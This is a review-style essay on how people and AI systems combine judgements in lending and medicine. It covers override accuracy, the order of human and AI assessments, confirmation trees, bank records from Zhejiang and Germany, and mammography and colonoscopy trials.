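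A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose the AI is right on 900 of 1,000 applications. An officer overrides it on the 50 where its reasons look strangest, correcting 35 errors and introducing 15 new ones, so 920 decisions are now correct. If she then overrides another 150 on weaker grounds, correcting 20 errors and introducing 130, the number of correct decisions falls to 810. An override improves accuracy only if the AI is more likely to be wrong than right on that application.

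How often an officer must be right for overrides to be profitable depends on their direction. At the baker's costs, an officer who approves loans against the AI's advice must be right more than five times in six, compared with more than once in six for one who declines loans against its advice. In Lu's experiment, the benefit came from fewer wrongful rejections, with no significant increase in risky approvals. That is good for applicants, but a lender would want to know the size of any increase, because one extra default could cancel the profit from several loans that would otherwise have been wrongly rejected.

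Lu varied the explanation, so his experiment does not test order. His account in the interview fits either workflow, because an evaluator can notice a recommendation that conflicts with her judgement whether or not she has recorded that judgement. The result suggests that a bank can make overrides more selective without changing the order.

### Discretion where the model lacks data

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) tested whether lenders improve on a credit model when they can depart from it more easily. The sample covered almost 500,000 borrowers and 428 lenders, which were suppliers that let business customers pay later. All the lenders used Credit2B, a platform on which a neural network predicted late payment and recommended a credit line for each customer. Half of them, chosen at random, also received a slider for adjusting the recommendation to reflect their expertise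 and private information.

Lenders with the slider increased their departures from the recommended credit line by 18% more than the other lenders did. They moved credit between customers without expanding their total lending, and their increases were larger on average than their cuts. Their customers' later payments and credit scores improved more than those of the other lenders' customers.

The improvement in credit risk came only from very opaque borrowers, meaning private firms with no public accounts and no social media presence. For public companies and private firms with social media accounts, lenders with the slider did no better than those without it. When several lenders competed for a customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks but gained more future sales. Costello and colleagues suggest that these lenders accepted more risk to win business, in which case their departures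 from the model weren't necessarily mistakes.

These results come from a short experiment on trade credit, and Costello serves on the platform's advisory board. The experiment did not directly test order, because both groups saw the model's recommendation first and the slider started there. Lenders may have adjusted too little from that starting point. The results do help to identify where a manual-first workflow could protect useful human judgement. A bank could ask lenders for a provisional judgement on businesses that leave few records, and skip that step for borrowers whose information is already in the model.

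### When people see explanations, and when they avoid them

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people each assessed ten loan applications. For each one, they judged whether the applicant was creditworthy, then saw advice from an AI that was right on 70% of the applications and could change their answer. Everyone answered before seeing the advice, so the experiment compares different explanations of the AI's advice under that order but doesn't test whether the order itself helps.

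One group saw only the advice. Other groups could explore the reasons for it through a dashboard, a chatbot with preset questions, a version of that chatbot that highlighted the factors the participant had relied on, or a free conversation with a system based on GPT-4.

| | Advice only | Dashboard | Preset chatbot | Chatbot using own factors | GPT-4 chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch rate | 31% | 57% | 58% | 57% | 57% |
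| Right first answers kept when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Wrong first answers corrected when the AI was right | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Average session in minutes | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

All four explanation tools made people switch to the AI's answer more often, including when their own answer had been right. Sessions with the GPT-4 chatbot took almost three times as long as those with advice alone. But accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups. Many participants had only a few cases of the kinds in the second and third rows, so the differences between columns are more informative than the exact percentages.

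Recording a judgement first therefore did not stop people from giving up correct answers when the AI could argue for its recommendation. The version that referred to people's own factors did not help either, although He and colleagues had designed it to make people compare their reasoning with the AI's. The researchers suspect that the explanations gave people a false sense of understanding. Those who used the GPT-4 chatbot were the worst at identifying which features had driven the AI's predictions.

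Lu's evaluators used the algorithm's factors to find its mistakes, whereas explanations mostly persuaded He's participants. Lu's evaluators were professionals, and inconsistent reasons gave them something specific to look for. A bank that adds explanations to a manual-first workflow should check whether its officers use them to test the AI or only to feel more comfortable agreeing with it.

Loan officers may not look at an AI's explanation if they can choose. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers on real $10,000 loans from a private US lender, with an AI's predictions of default risk. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought the predictions and avoided the explanations.

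Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance, because an explanation might have forced participants to choose between their bonus and treating someone fairly. The avoidance faded when the explanations were described as purely financial or when the borrowers' demographics were hidden. In a second experiment, people undervalued explanations that would have complemented their private information and made their decisions more accurate.

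The experiment tests whether people choose to see information, not the effect of seeing it earlier or later. Its results matter for mixed workflows, where officers decide what to open. If a bank pays officers according to repayment and puts the AI's reasons behind a button, the officers may never see reasons that would have led them to question its recommendation. Lu's results suggest that showing the reasons by default could be worthwhile.

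### A trial in a commercial bank

A trial now under way could provide evidence from officers' ordinary work. *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking* (Su, 2025) is a registered plan to give 100 of 200 loan officers one of two versions of an AI assistant, with 50 officers using each, and to follow about 5,000 applications. The assistant is a general AI model trained further on the bank's past lending. Officers are due to use it from September 2025 to September 2026, and the trial is due to end a year later. The registration includes no results.

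The trial is registered to compare decisions made with and without the assistant, so it is not designed to test order. The researchers will record the officer's assessment, the AI's assessment and the final action. If officers make their assessment before seeing the AI's, those records will show how often they switch and whether they do so selectively. The main outcomes are the approval rate and the performance of approved loans, so the trial will still lack repayment data on rejected applicants.

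Su and colleagues could study the effect of order by randomly varying when officers with the assistant see its assessment. They would need to compare approvals separately for applications the AI assesses favourably and unfavourably, and wait long enough to see which loans go bad.

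## Combining independent human and AI judgements by rule

In most of the experiments described so far, one person had to decide how much weight to give the AI, and people often did this badly. An independent workflow leaves that decision to a rule. A cautious bank could require both the officer and the AI to approve a loan, but it would then lose every good borrower either one misjudged. Another rule, called the hybrid confirmation tree, brings in a second person.

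### How the tree works

*Confirmation trees* (Andersen, Analytis and colleagues, 2023) proposed the rule and tested it on skin lesions. A person and an AI system first classify the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person classifies the case, and her answer is final. At least one person therefore always supports the final answer. In the loan example, the officer would approve the baker's loan and the AI would decline it, so the bank asks a colleague to decide.

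The first step is the same as in a manual-first workflow. If the officer and the AI then disagree, the tree sends the decision to someone with no earlier answer to defend, rather than leaving the officer to decide whether to give up her own.

If pH is each person's chance of being right and pAI is the AI's, the tree can reach the right answer in three ways:

accuracy = pH·pAI + pH(1 − pAI)pH + (1 − pH)pAI·pH

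The first term is the probability that the officer and the AI are both right. The second is the probability that only the officer is right and the colleague sides with her, and the third is the probability that only the AI is right and the colleague sides with it. If officers are right on 70% of applications and the AI on 80%, the sum is 0.560 + 0.098 + 0.168, or 82.6%.

Now suppose one officer works manual-first. When her answer is right and the advice is wrong, she keeps her answer 80% of the time. When her answer is wrong and the advice is right, she adopts the advice only 34% of the time. Both rates come from the reanalysis described below. Her accuracy is 0.560 + 0.14 × 0.80 + 0.24 × 0.34, or 75.4%. To match the tree's accuracy while still resisting wrong advice 80% of the time, she would have to adopt right advice about 64% of the time.

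The formula assumes that there are two possible answers, that both officers are equally accurate, and that the officers and the AI make their mistakes independently. It therefore requires the colleague to be right on 70% of the contested applications, even though these are likely to be harder than the rest. The calculation for the single officer assumes that she never changes an answer that the AI confirms. Both calculations treat a default and a wrongful rejection as equally bad.

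### A reanalysis of ten datasets

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied the tree to ten datasets from earlier experiments, with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. For each case, they worked out what the tree would have decided given the AI's answer and those of each possible pair of people who had judged the case without AI. They compared the tree's accuracy with that of people who had received the AI's advice.

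| Task | AI's accuracy | Did advised people answer first? | Gain from the tree (points) | Second person needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 87% | No | 6.6 | 49% |
| Rearrest | 67% | Yes | 5.8 | 38% |
| Skin lesions, 20 dermatologists | 83% | Yes | 4.7 | 35% |
| Deepfake videos | 78% | Yes | 4.6 | 42% |
| Skin lesions, 109 dermatologists | 80% | Yes | 3.3 | 33% |
| News headlines | 52% | No | 3.0 | 48% |
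| Colonoscopy, experts | 79% | No | 2.2 | 20% |
| Tone of book reviews | 84% | No | 2.2 | 22% |
| Colonoscopy, non-experts | 79% | No | 1.1 | 25% |
| Tone of beer reviews | 84% | No | 0.3 | 30% |

The tree did better in every dataset, with a pooled gain of 4.45 percentage points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). The simple average of the ten gains is 3.4 points. The pooled figure is probably higher because the rearrest data, where the gain was large, account for 1,983 of the 3,220 cases. In four of the ten datasets, the interval for the gain includes zero.

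The comparison includes both orders. The average gain was 4.6 points over people who had answered before seeing the AI's answer and 2.6 points over those who saw it from the start. (The colonoscopy doctors had judged the same videos alone, but at least two weeks earlier.) People who see the AI's answer from the start may follow it more readily, which would leave the tree less to add, but the tasks and AI systems differ too much to tell from these averages.

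The person and the AI disagreed in about 34 of every 100 cases. The AI was right in 21 of those and wrong in 13. The table shows how often each way of settling these disagreements gave the right answer. The last column is a rough calculation from the averages.

| Who settles the disagreement | AI right (21 cases) | AI wrong (13 cases) | Right answers out of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same person, after seeing the advice | 34% | 80% | 17.5 |
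| A second person, without seeing the advice | 71% | 47% | 21.0 |
| Always the AI | 100% | 0% | 21.0 |

Tie-breakers sided with a correct AI twice as often as advised people deferred to one. They were much worse at rejecting a wrong AI, because the cases that mislead the AI also tend to mislead people. The tree performed better overall because the AI was right in most disagreements. On these averages, however, the tie-breaker did no better than a rule of always siding with the AI, which would need no people.

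### Why advised people did worse

Berger and colleagues used signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise, to separate two possible weaknesses. People may be unable to tell right advice from wrong, or they may be too reluctant to take any advice. The calculation uses the share of right advice that people adopt (the hit rate) and the share of wrong advice that they adopt (the false alarm rate), both among disagreements:

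discrimination d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

response bias c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A d′ of zero means people adopt wrong advice as often as right advice. A positive c means they tend to reject advice, and a negative c means they tend to accept it.

The single officer in the worked example has a hit rate of 34% and a false alarm rate of 20%, so her d′ is 0.43 and her c is 0.63. She is poor at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to take either. If she took advice as readily as her limited ability to judge it justified, her accuracy would rise from 75.4% to 80.4%, which is barely better than copying the AI and still below the tree's 82.6%. To match the tree, she would also have to get better at recognising good advice.

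The remedy depends on the task. For the hotel reviews, unaided people were right only 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so advised people could have matched or beaten the tree just by taking more advice. For the book reviews, unaided people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. Tie-breakers that accurate are hard to beat, and advised people would have needed to be much better at telling good advice from bad to match them.

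In 37 of 41 comparisons, the model correctly identified whether the tree or the advised people did better. The researchers calculated the hit and false alarm rates from the same data, which weakens this test. In four datasets, nobody had answered both with and without advice, so the researchers had to infer these rates by comparing separate groups.

### When the AI explains itself

Four of the datasets also included groups who received explanations from the AI. These 16 groups made another 50,390 decisions. Berger and colleagues counted the tree as more accurate than 11 of the groups, about as accurate as two and less accurate than three.

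The count overstates the tree's advantage. Three of the 11 groups saw highlighted words or example reviews but not the AI's answer, so they had no recommendation to follow. Among the other eight, the 95% interval for the gain excludes zero only for the larger group of dermatologists, where the tree did about 3 points better.

All three losses were on the hotel reviews. People who saw the AI's answer and a statement of its accuracy did 6 points better than the tree, and those who saw its answer with a heatmap of the text did 4 points better. The tree did badly because its tie-breakers were little better than chance on this task. With people right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, the formula gives the tree an accuracy of 69%.

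### The tie-breaker's skill

In the studies where the same people worked both with and without advice, Berger and colleagues sorted participants into thirds by their unaided accuracy. The table shows how many points the tree gained or lost compared with giving the first person AI advice.

| First person | Average gain | Weak tie-breaker | Middling tie-breaker | Strong tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
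| Weak | 8.0 | −1.0 | 9.3 | 17.0 |
| Middling | 3.2 | −3.3 | 3.3 | 9.7 |
| Strong | 1.9 | −2.9 | 2.1 | 5.6 |

The researchers suggest giving the tie-breaking role to senior staff, who would see only the contested cases. A bank could have junior officers make the first assessment and a senior underwriter break ties. The evidence that strong tie-breakers help is convincing, but the reported gains are probably too large. The researchers ranked people by the same unaided answers they used to break ties, so some "strong" tie-breakers were merely lucky on those cases. In the larger dermatology study, each doctor had diagnosed only 15 lesions.

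### What the simulation leaves out

The tree uses more labour than the workflow it beats, because it needs a second person in 20% to 49% of cases. (The paper's results section gives 22% as the lowest figure, but its discussion gives 20%, which matches its table.) A fairer comparison would give the advised officer equivalent extra resources, such as more time or a colleague to consult.

Nobody in these datasets worked as a tie-breaker. In a bank, the colleague would know from receiving the file that the officer and the AI had disagreed. If she could also see their answers, both could anchor her. The first officer might also read less carefully if she expects a colleague to catch her mistakes.

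Lending adds a problem that the ten datasets could not show. The baker's loan officer has visited the shop, while the AI and the colleague have only the file. If both misread the same thin credit history, they will outvote the officer, even though she knows more about the business. She could write up her visit for the colleague, but her notes would probably reveal her opinion.

### When people make the same mistakes

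The companion paper by Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), *The hybrid confirmation tree*, models the effect of shared errors. Suppose the colleague reaches the same answer as the first officer on some fraction α of applications, as if she had copied it, and judges the rest independently. With the earlier figures, and an AI whose errors are still independent, the tree's accuracy is:

accuracy = 0.826 − 0.126α

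If α is 0.3, accuracy falls to 78.8%, below the AI's 80%. The tree still does better than the single advised officer unless α is above about 0.57. Officers with the same training and lending manual could easily overlap by 0.3.

When errors are shared, a majority vote can be less accurate than any of its members. Suppose two officers and an AI are each right on 60 of 100 applications. All three are right on 40 of them. On the other 60, two of the three make the same mistake, with each possible pair doing so on 20. The majority is then right on only 40 applications.

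Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that the only fixed rules guaranteed to avoid this kind of failure are those that in effect always follow the same party. This holds even if everyone's probabilities are well calibrated, as the AI's were in the fact-checking experiment. The one safe exception is to let another party overrule the usual decision-maker when that party is completely certain, because calibration means that the certainty is justified. Any other rule can be guaranteed to avoid the failure only if the parties' errors are independent or there are data on how they overlap. A bank should therefore test the tree on past applications, although it will lack outcomes for those it rejected.

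### Compared with three people, and with the AI alone

The companion paper also compares the tree with a majority vote of three people, in which the third votes only if the first two disagree. In the worked example, the majority vote is right on 78.4% of applications and needs an average of 2.42 officers. The tree is right on 82.6%. It needs an average of 1.38 officers, because a second officer is needed only on the 38% of applications where the first officer and the AI disagree.

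In six datasets on skin cancer, deepfakes, rearrest and geopolitical forecasting, the tree was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate than the majority vote and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. It also did better than votes by as many as 15 people. This is good evidence for using the tree in settings that already use several opinions, such as breast cancer screening, where European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each scan.

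But the tree was less accurate than the AI alone in all six datasets, whereas in the 2023 test on skin lesions it was more accurate. The tree lets two people overrule the AI, which improves accuracy only if two people who agree are more likely to be right than the AI is. If officers are each right 70% of the time, the odds that two who agree are right are 49 to 9, or about 84%. The tree would therefore be less accurate than an AI that is right more often than that. The more recent of the two forecasting datasets used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, and the gap would probably be larger with a better model.

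The tree does make it easy for a bank to allow for the different costs of its errors because, as Berger and colleagues point out, the AI's cut-off can be moved. If the AI declined everyone, a loan would need the approval of both officers, and if it approved everyone, one officer's approval would be enough. Settings in between give intermediate results. Given the costs in the baker's case, a bank would set the cut-off so that the AI declined readily.

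### Using confidence to combine or divide the work

A vote doesn't account for how sure each party is. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) uses logistic regression to weight each judgement by the confidence behind it. On a neuroscience forecasting task, adding human judgements to those of language models consistently improved accuracy, even though the people were less accurate than the models. This method works if confidence is well calibrated and different cases are hard for people and models. Unlike the tree, it also needs past cases with known outcomes to set the weights.

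Confidence can also determine who decides each case. In the fact-checking experiment, letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about and giving people the rest did better than any other policy tested, and the radiology experiment led to a similar recommendation. According to Agarwal and colleagues, at least 7.7% of people's wrong answers came from mistakes in combining the AI's estimate with their own view. Dividing up the cases avoids many of these mistakes.

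No experiment has compared this policy directly with the tree, but an invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose the AI is confident on half of the applications and is right on 95% of those and 65% of the rest, so its overall accuracy is again 80%. Officers are right on 70% of each half, and all errors are independent.

| Policy | Correct out of 100 | Officer assessments |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 80.0 | 0 |
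| Tree on every application | 82.6 | 138 |
| AI decides when confident; one officer decides the rest | 82.5 | 50 |
| AI decides when confident; tree on the rest | 85.7 | 72 |

Dividing up the cases is almost as accurate as the tree and takes little more than a third of the labour. Using the tree only where the AI's confidence is low does better than either. But dividing up the cases and using the tree selectively both leave half of the applications without human review, which may be unacceptable where the law requires, or the bank's customers expect, a person to approve each decision. Both policies also depend on the AI's confidence being low when it is likely to be wrong. If the AI makes a confident mistake because of the baker's thin credit history, no officer will see his file.

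## Records and rules from systems in use

Records from lenders and hospitals cover months or years of real decisions by people accountable for the results. But organisations rarely randomise whether people make their own judgement before or after seeing the AI's recommendation, so the records mostly show how people perform within one workflow.

### Loan officers at a Zhejiang lender

*The Value of Man in AI Man* analyses the records of a company in Zhejiang, China, that lends to small business owners. A customer officer helps the applicant complete the application. The AI system adds more than 20,000 variables from sources such as the national credit registry, and produces a report that recommends approval or refusal, a credit limit, an interest rate and a term. The company then assigns the application at random to a loan officer, who interviews the applicant and the customer officer online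 for about 30 minutes, makes the final decision and writes down the reasons. The workflow is AI-first because the AI report is ready before the interview begins.

The study covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of them. It suggests loan terms even when it recommends refusal.

| Average per loan | AI's terms | Officers' terms |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit (yuan) | 126,947 | 161,846 |
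| Interest rate | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Term (months) | 16.6 | 24.6 |
| Profit (yuan) | 12,109 (estimated) | 13,153 |

By this estimate, the officers earned the company about 9% more than the AI's terms would have, and *The Value of Man in AI Man* reports that they added value on 57% of the loans. However, their credit limits were also 27% higher than the AI's. Average profit divided by average limit was 8.1% for the officers and 9.5% for the AI, so the officers' advantage came from lending more.

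The gain was also uneven, averaging 0.2% of the amount lent with a standard deviation of 6.2 percentage points. The officers' changes reduced the estimated profit on 43% of the loans.

### What the AI's terms would have earned

The company never issued these loans on the AI's terms, so the researchers estimated the profit those terms would have earned. They assumed that borrowers given a lower limit would have drawn proportionally less money and repaid as they actually did. Where the AI had recommended refusing a loan, they assumed that the company would have lent the money to someone else at the previous month's average interest rate.

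The result depends heavily on the first assumption, as an example from the paper shows. The AI recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8% interest, and the officer approved 200,000 yuan at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000 yuan, and the company made 5,933 yuan. Because the AI's limit was half the officer's, the researchers assumed that the borrower would have drawn only 50,000 yuan under it, for a profit of 3,491 yuan. They therefore credited the officer with adding 2,442 yuan.

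But the AI's limit would have let this borrower draw the full 100,000 yuan. If he had, the same method gives a profit of about 6,982 yuan on the AI's terms, and the officer's decision would have cost the company about 1,050 yuan.

The researchers think it unrealistic that borrowers would draw the same amount whatever their limit. They found that drawings rise nearly in step with limits, even after allowing for borrowers' characteristics. Some of that pattern may arise because officers give higher limits to people who need more money. If so, a lower limit would reduce drawings by less than the study assumes.

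The study also has a weakness in how it treats refusals. If an officer approves a loan that the AI would have refused and the borrower defaults, the study assumes that the AI's replacement borrower would have defaulted too, so the AI gets no credit for spotting the risk. This matters less at the Zhejiang company, where very few borrowers failed to repay the principal. The company pursues debts hard and may contact a borrower's relatives and business associates. At the baker's bank, where a default costs far more, the same assumption could make officers look much better than they are.

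### What the records leave out

Chinese data protection rules prevent the company from keeping information on rejected applicants, so the records cover only approved loans. The researchers argue that this does little harm to their comparison. According to the company, officers rarely reject an application that the AI recommends approving, so the missing applications are mostly ones that both the AI and the officer would reject.

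Even if that is right, the records aren't enough to work out how often officers override the AI. For every 1,000 loans in the study, officers approved 609 against the AI's recommendation. If they also refused 3,000 applications that the AI recommended refusing, they overrode 17% of its recommendations to refuse. If they refused only 300, they overrode 67%.

The main limitation for the question of order is that the company has no group in which officers judge first, and its officers record no provisional judgements. Officers decided alone between 2016 and 2020, and the AI decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023. But the company hired different officers for the current system, regulators have since capped its interest rates, and it now competes for a broader range of borrowers. Differences in profit between these periods would therefore be weak evidence about the effect of order.

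### When officers added value and when they reduced it

The records are more useful for comparing loans within the AI-first workflow. The researchers used officers' written comments to identify soft information, and other records to identify conflicts of interest, fatigue and possible distrust of the AI. The table shows, in percentage points of the amount lent, how the officers' estimated contribution differed between loans with and without each feature.

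| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | All of 2024 | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long comment by the officer | 25% | +0.37 | +0.26 | +0.48 |
| Comment on business prospects | 14% | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.47 |
| Comment on family support | 13% | +0.46 | +0.20 | +0.79 |
| Comment explaining a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15% | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
| Referral by a client or acquaintance | 34% | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.15 |
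| Officer and borrower from the same province | 5% | −1.00 | −1.57 | −0.31 |
| Customer officer based in a remote region | 13% | −0.60 | −0.88 | −0.20 |
| Officer behind colleagues on approvals | 41% | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | 38% | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had processed | 18% | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| Approval at a peak hour | 26% | −0.23 | 0.00 | −0.60 |
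| Approval around a public holiday | 5% | −0.39 | −0.22 | −0.85 |

All the differences for the full year are statistically significant. On a loan of 100,000 yuan, officers contributed about 460 yuan more if their comments mentioned family support, and about 1,000 yuan less if they came from the same province as the borrower. But each feature, together with controls for the month, industry and officer, explains only 1% to 2% of the variation, so readers can't use the table to tell which individual decisions were good.

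The method may exaggerate the gains from soft information, though some gain is plausible because an interview can reveal things that the AI's data don't contain. Officers have to justify their decisions, so they probably write more when they raise the limit, and the researchers assumed that a higher limit means more borrowing and more profit. When they instead assumed that people would borrow the same amount up to the AI's limit, only two of the five measures of soft information remained significant, compared with all three measures of conflicting incentives. The evidence that those incentives do harm is therefore stronger.

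The company displayed everyone's approvals on a large screen in the meeting room, which put officers under pressure to keep up. An officer who had fallen behind could catch up by approving a loan that the AI recommended refusing. Asking her for a provisional judgement first would not remove that incentive, and might only lead her to enter "approve" earlier.

The evidence of algorithm aversion (unwillingness to use an algorithm's advice even when it is better) is indirect. The researchers reason that the AI handles borrowers with several loans better than people do, so officers who changed its terms in those cases probably trusted it too little. They also count requests for documents that the AI had already processed as a sign of aversion, but an officer might equally make such a request out of care. The result for these requests was no longer significant when the researchers considered all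 the features together.

The document requests matter for the choice of order because an officer who judges before seeing the AI's recommendation would need to read much of the same material. If rereading it adds nothing, the company would do better to have officers concentrate on the interview, as the "divide-and-conquer" strategy recommends. It could still ask them for a provisional judgement based on the interview.

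In July 2024, the company began to base half of each officer's evaluation on the default rate of her loans. After that, comments about business prospects and family support were associated with larger gains, and shared origins with smaller losses. But peak hours and borrowers with several loans were associated with larger losses than before. The company had no comparison group and reorganised its lending department at about the same time, so the new policy may not explain all of these changes. Still, they show that the value of officers' judgement can shift considerably while the order of human judgement and AI recommendations stays the same.

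### Traffic lights in German consumer credit

German banks often let a system decide the clear cases and leave the rest to people. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, FAccT 2025) covers consumer loans of up to about €1 million and draws on a round table with 13 experts and interviews with 19, ten of whom worked for lenders.

Front-desk staff enter the applicant's details, and the bank's system combines them with account data and an external credit score, usually from the agency SCHUFA. It then shows a green light for approval, a red light for rejection or a yellow light if the result is unclear. The interviewees described these systems as sets of rules written under management's direction, with no machine learning.

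A yellow light sends the application to a risk analyst, who can consider other information and decides largely independently of the system. When the light is green or red, front-desk staff have no authority to decide, according to HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), an article by the same research group.

This is a mixed workflow. Yellow marks the case as difficult without suggesting an answer, so the analyst has less to anchor on than she would with a recommendation. But she can still see the rating and the credit score, and the process doesn't require her to form a view before looking at them.

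Dividing cases by confidence also worked best in the fact-checking experiment. But the experimenters could use known answers to decide which cases people should see, while a bank's management sets the limits of the yellow range without outcomes for rejected applicants.

The system can also give a definite answer that is wrong. One adviser described a couple in which the husband had taken severance pay ten months before his pension was due to start. The money would easily last until then, but the system treated him as having no income. In such cases, staff can bypass the system and have someone assess the application manually, but this depends on a member of staff noticing that the red light makes no sense. Someone who applies online may have nobody to notice it, and the form may have no field for an explanation.

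Züger and colleagues identify several conditions that affect whether people like these staff can make a meaningful contribution:

- **Freedom to decide.** An analyst who can reassess the whole case has more influence than one who can only confirm a recommendation.
- **Knowledge of the system.** Some staff thought that they were using AI when they were using fixed rules, which makes it hard to judge when to question the result.
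- **Incentives and treatment of errors.** Staff may lend more if the bank rewards volume, and may stick to the recommendation if they fear punishment for a wrong decision.
- **Contact, experience and professional role.** Talking to applicants helps front-desk staff to catch input errors and unusual cases. Experience speeds up decisions but can harden into bias, and people who see judgement as central to their job may depart from the system more often.
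- **Design of the system.** The data, the interface and the ways of escalating a case determine what people can notice and correct. Supervisors also need enough technical knowledge to check the system, and a way to record its errors so that the bank can fix them.

They also list outside pressures, such as staff shortages and the law. They don't separately list the order in which people see the case and the recommendation. Freedom to decide is a similar item, but an analyst may have full authority to depart from a rating and still anchor on it. The study did not measure the accuracy of decisions, so it can't show which of these conditions matter most.

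### Loan consultants who no longer decide

Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021), in *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?*, studied a large banking group where consultants could initially change or ignore an advisory system's recommendations. Since 2017, a new version of the system has decided on its own whether to grant private loans of up to $100,000 and on what terms. Consultants now enter the customer's data and pass on the result.

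The bank made the change partly because it had too few qualified consultants and online competitors could approve loans faster. It also blamed high default rates on consultants' inconsistent and subjective decisions. The researchers interviewed 53 people at the bank and 11 at the company that supplied the system. They asked how the change affected consultants' sense of their profession, not whether the new loans performed better.

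Consultants don't know how the system reaches its decisions but, according to the University of Passau, still have to justify them to customers. A former chief executive of the supplier recalled that consultants, who had defined themselves by their authority to lend, began to ask what they were there for. The order of judgement and recommendation no longer affects these loans, because a consultant's opinion of the applicant can influence the decision only through the data she enters.

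The Zhejiang company instead brought officers back after more than two years of automated lending. Under its interest rate cap, it could no longer charge enough to cover the riskiest loans, and it wanted to reach borrowers for whom soft information matters more. The German-speaking bank's system handles small standard loans, where a consultant probably has less to add.

### Sorting breast scans before anyone reads them

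MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, tested whether AI could identify which scans need the usual two radiologists. The AI scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each scan without AI.

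*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), a systematic review, reports that the AI group detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women against 5.0 in the comparison group, with 44% less reading work. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so the final analysis covered interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after screening has missed them.

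Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, report these results for 105,915 women.

| | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

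The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial does not establish the reduction in AusDoc's headline. The AI-supported workflow did meet its target of being no more than 20% worse, and the higher share of cancers detected was statistically significant.

MASAI is strong evidence for that workflow as a whole, but it can't separate the effect of sorting scans from the effect of helping radiologists read them. It also didn't include radiologists who used the AI only after their own assessment. Sorting alone may influence radiologists, because one who knows that a scan has gone to a single reader also knows that the AI did not give it the highest score. If she looks less carefully as a result, she is more likely to miss a cancer that the AI has also missed.

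Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, kept the radiologists unaware of the AI's result. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how the AI acted as an independent third reader, and a high enough AI score sent a case to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. The workflow was independent up to that meeting. The systematic review reports that one radiologist plus the AI detected at least as many cancers as two radiologists (ratio 1.04, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09).

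The two trials can't settle which workflow is better, because they used different comparisons and populations. The review calculates a pooled result from them and a Korean study but advises against using it, because the three studies were designed to answer different questions.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) describes a design used in German screening centres that combines two orders. Some scans were read AI-first, with the software labelling them as normal before a radiologist read them. The most suspicious scans were read manual-first, and if the radiologist judged one to be clear, the software then showed a warning and prompted her to look again.

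*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports the German results for 463,094 women: 6.7 cancers were found per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. A similar share of each group was called back for more tests. Radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways. A bank could copy the late warning by showing a loan officer the AI's assessment only after she approves a loan that the AI rates as very risky. She would then form her own view on every application but reconsider only a few.

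### Detecting polyps without AI after using it

Regular use of AI might also weaken the skills that people need when it fails. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI can mark possible growths on the screen while the doctor is still looking. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists colonoscopy among the tasks with the strongest evidence that AI helps.

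Four Polish centres introduced an AI system for colonoscopy at the end of 2021, then used it on some days and not on others. Researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Examinations | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
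|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the AI become less attentive or motivated when they work without it.

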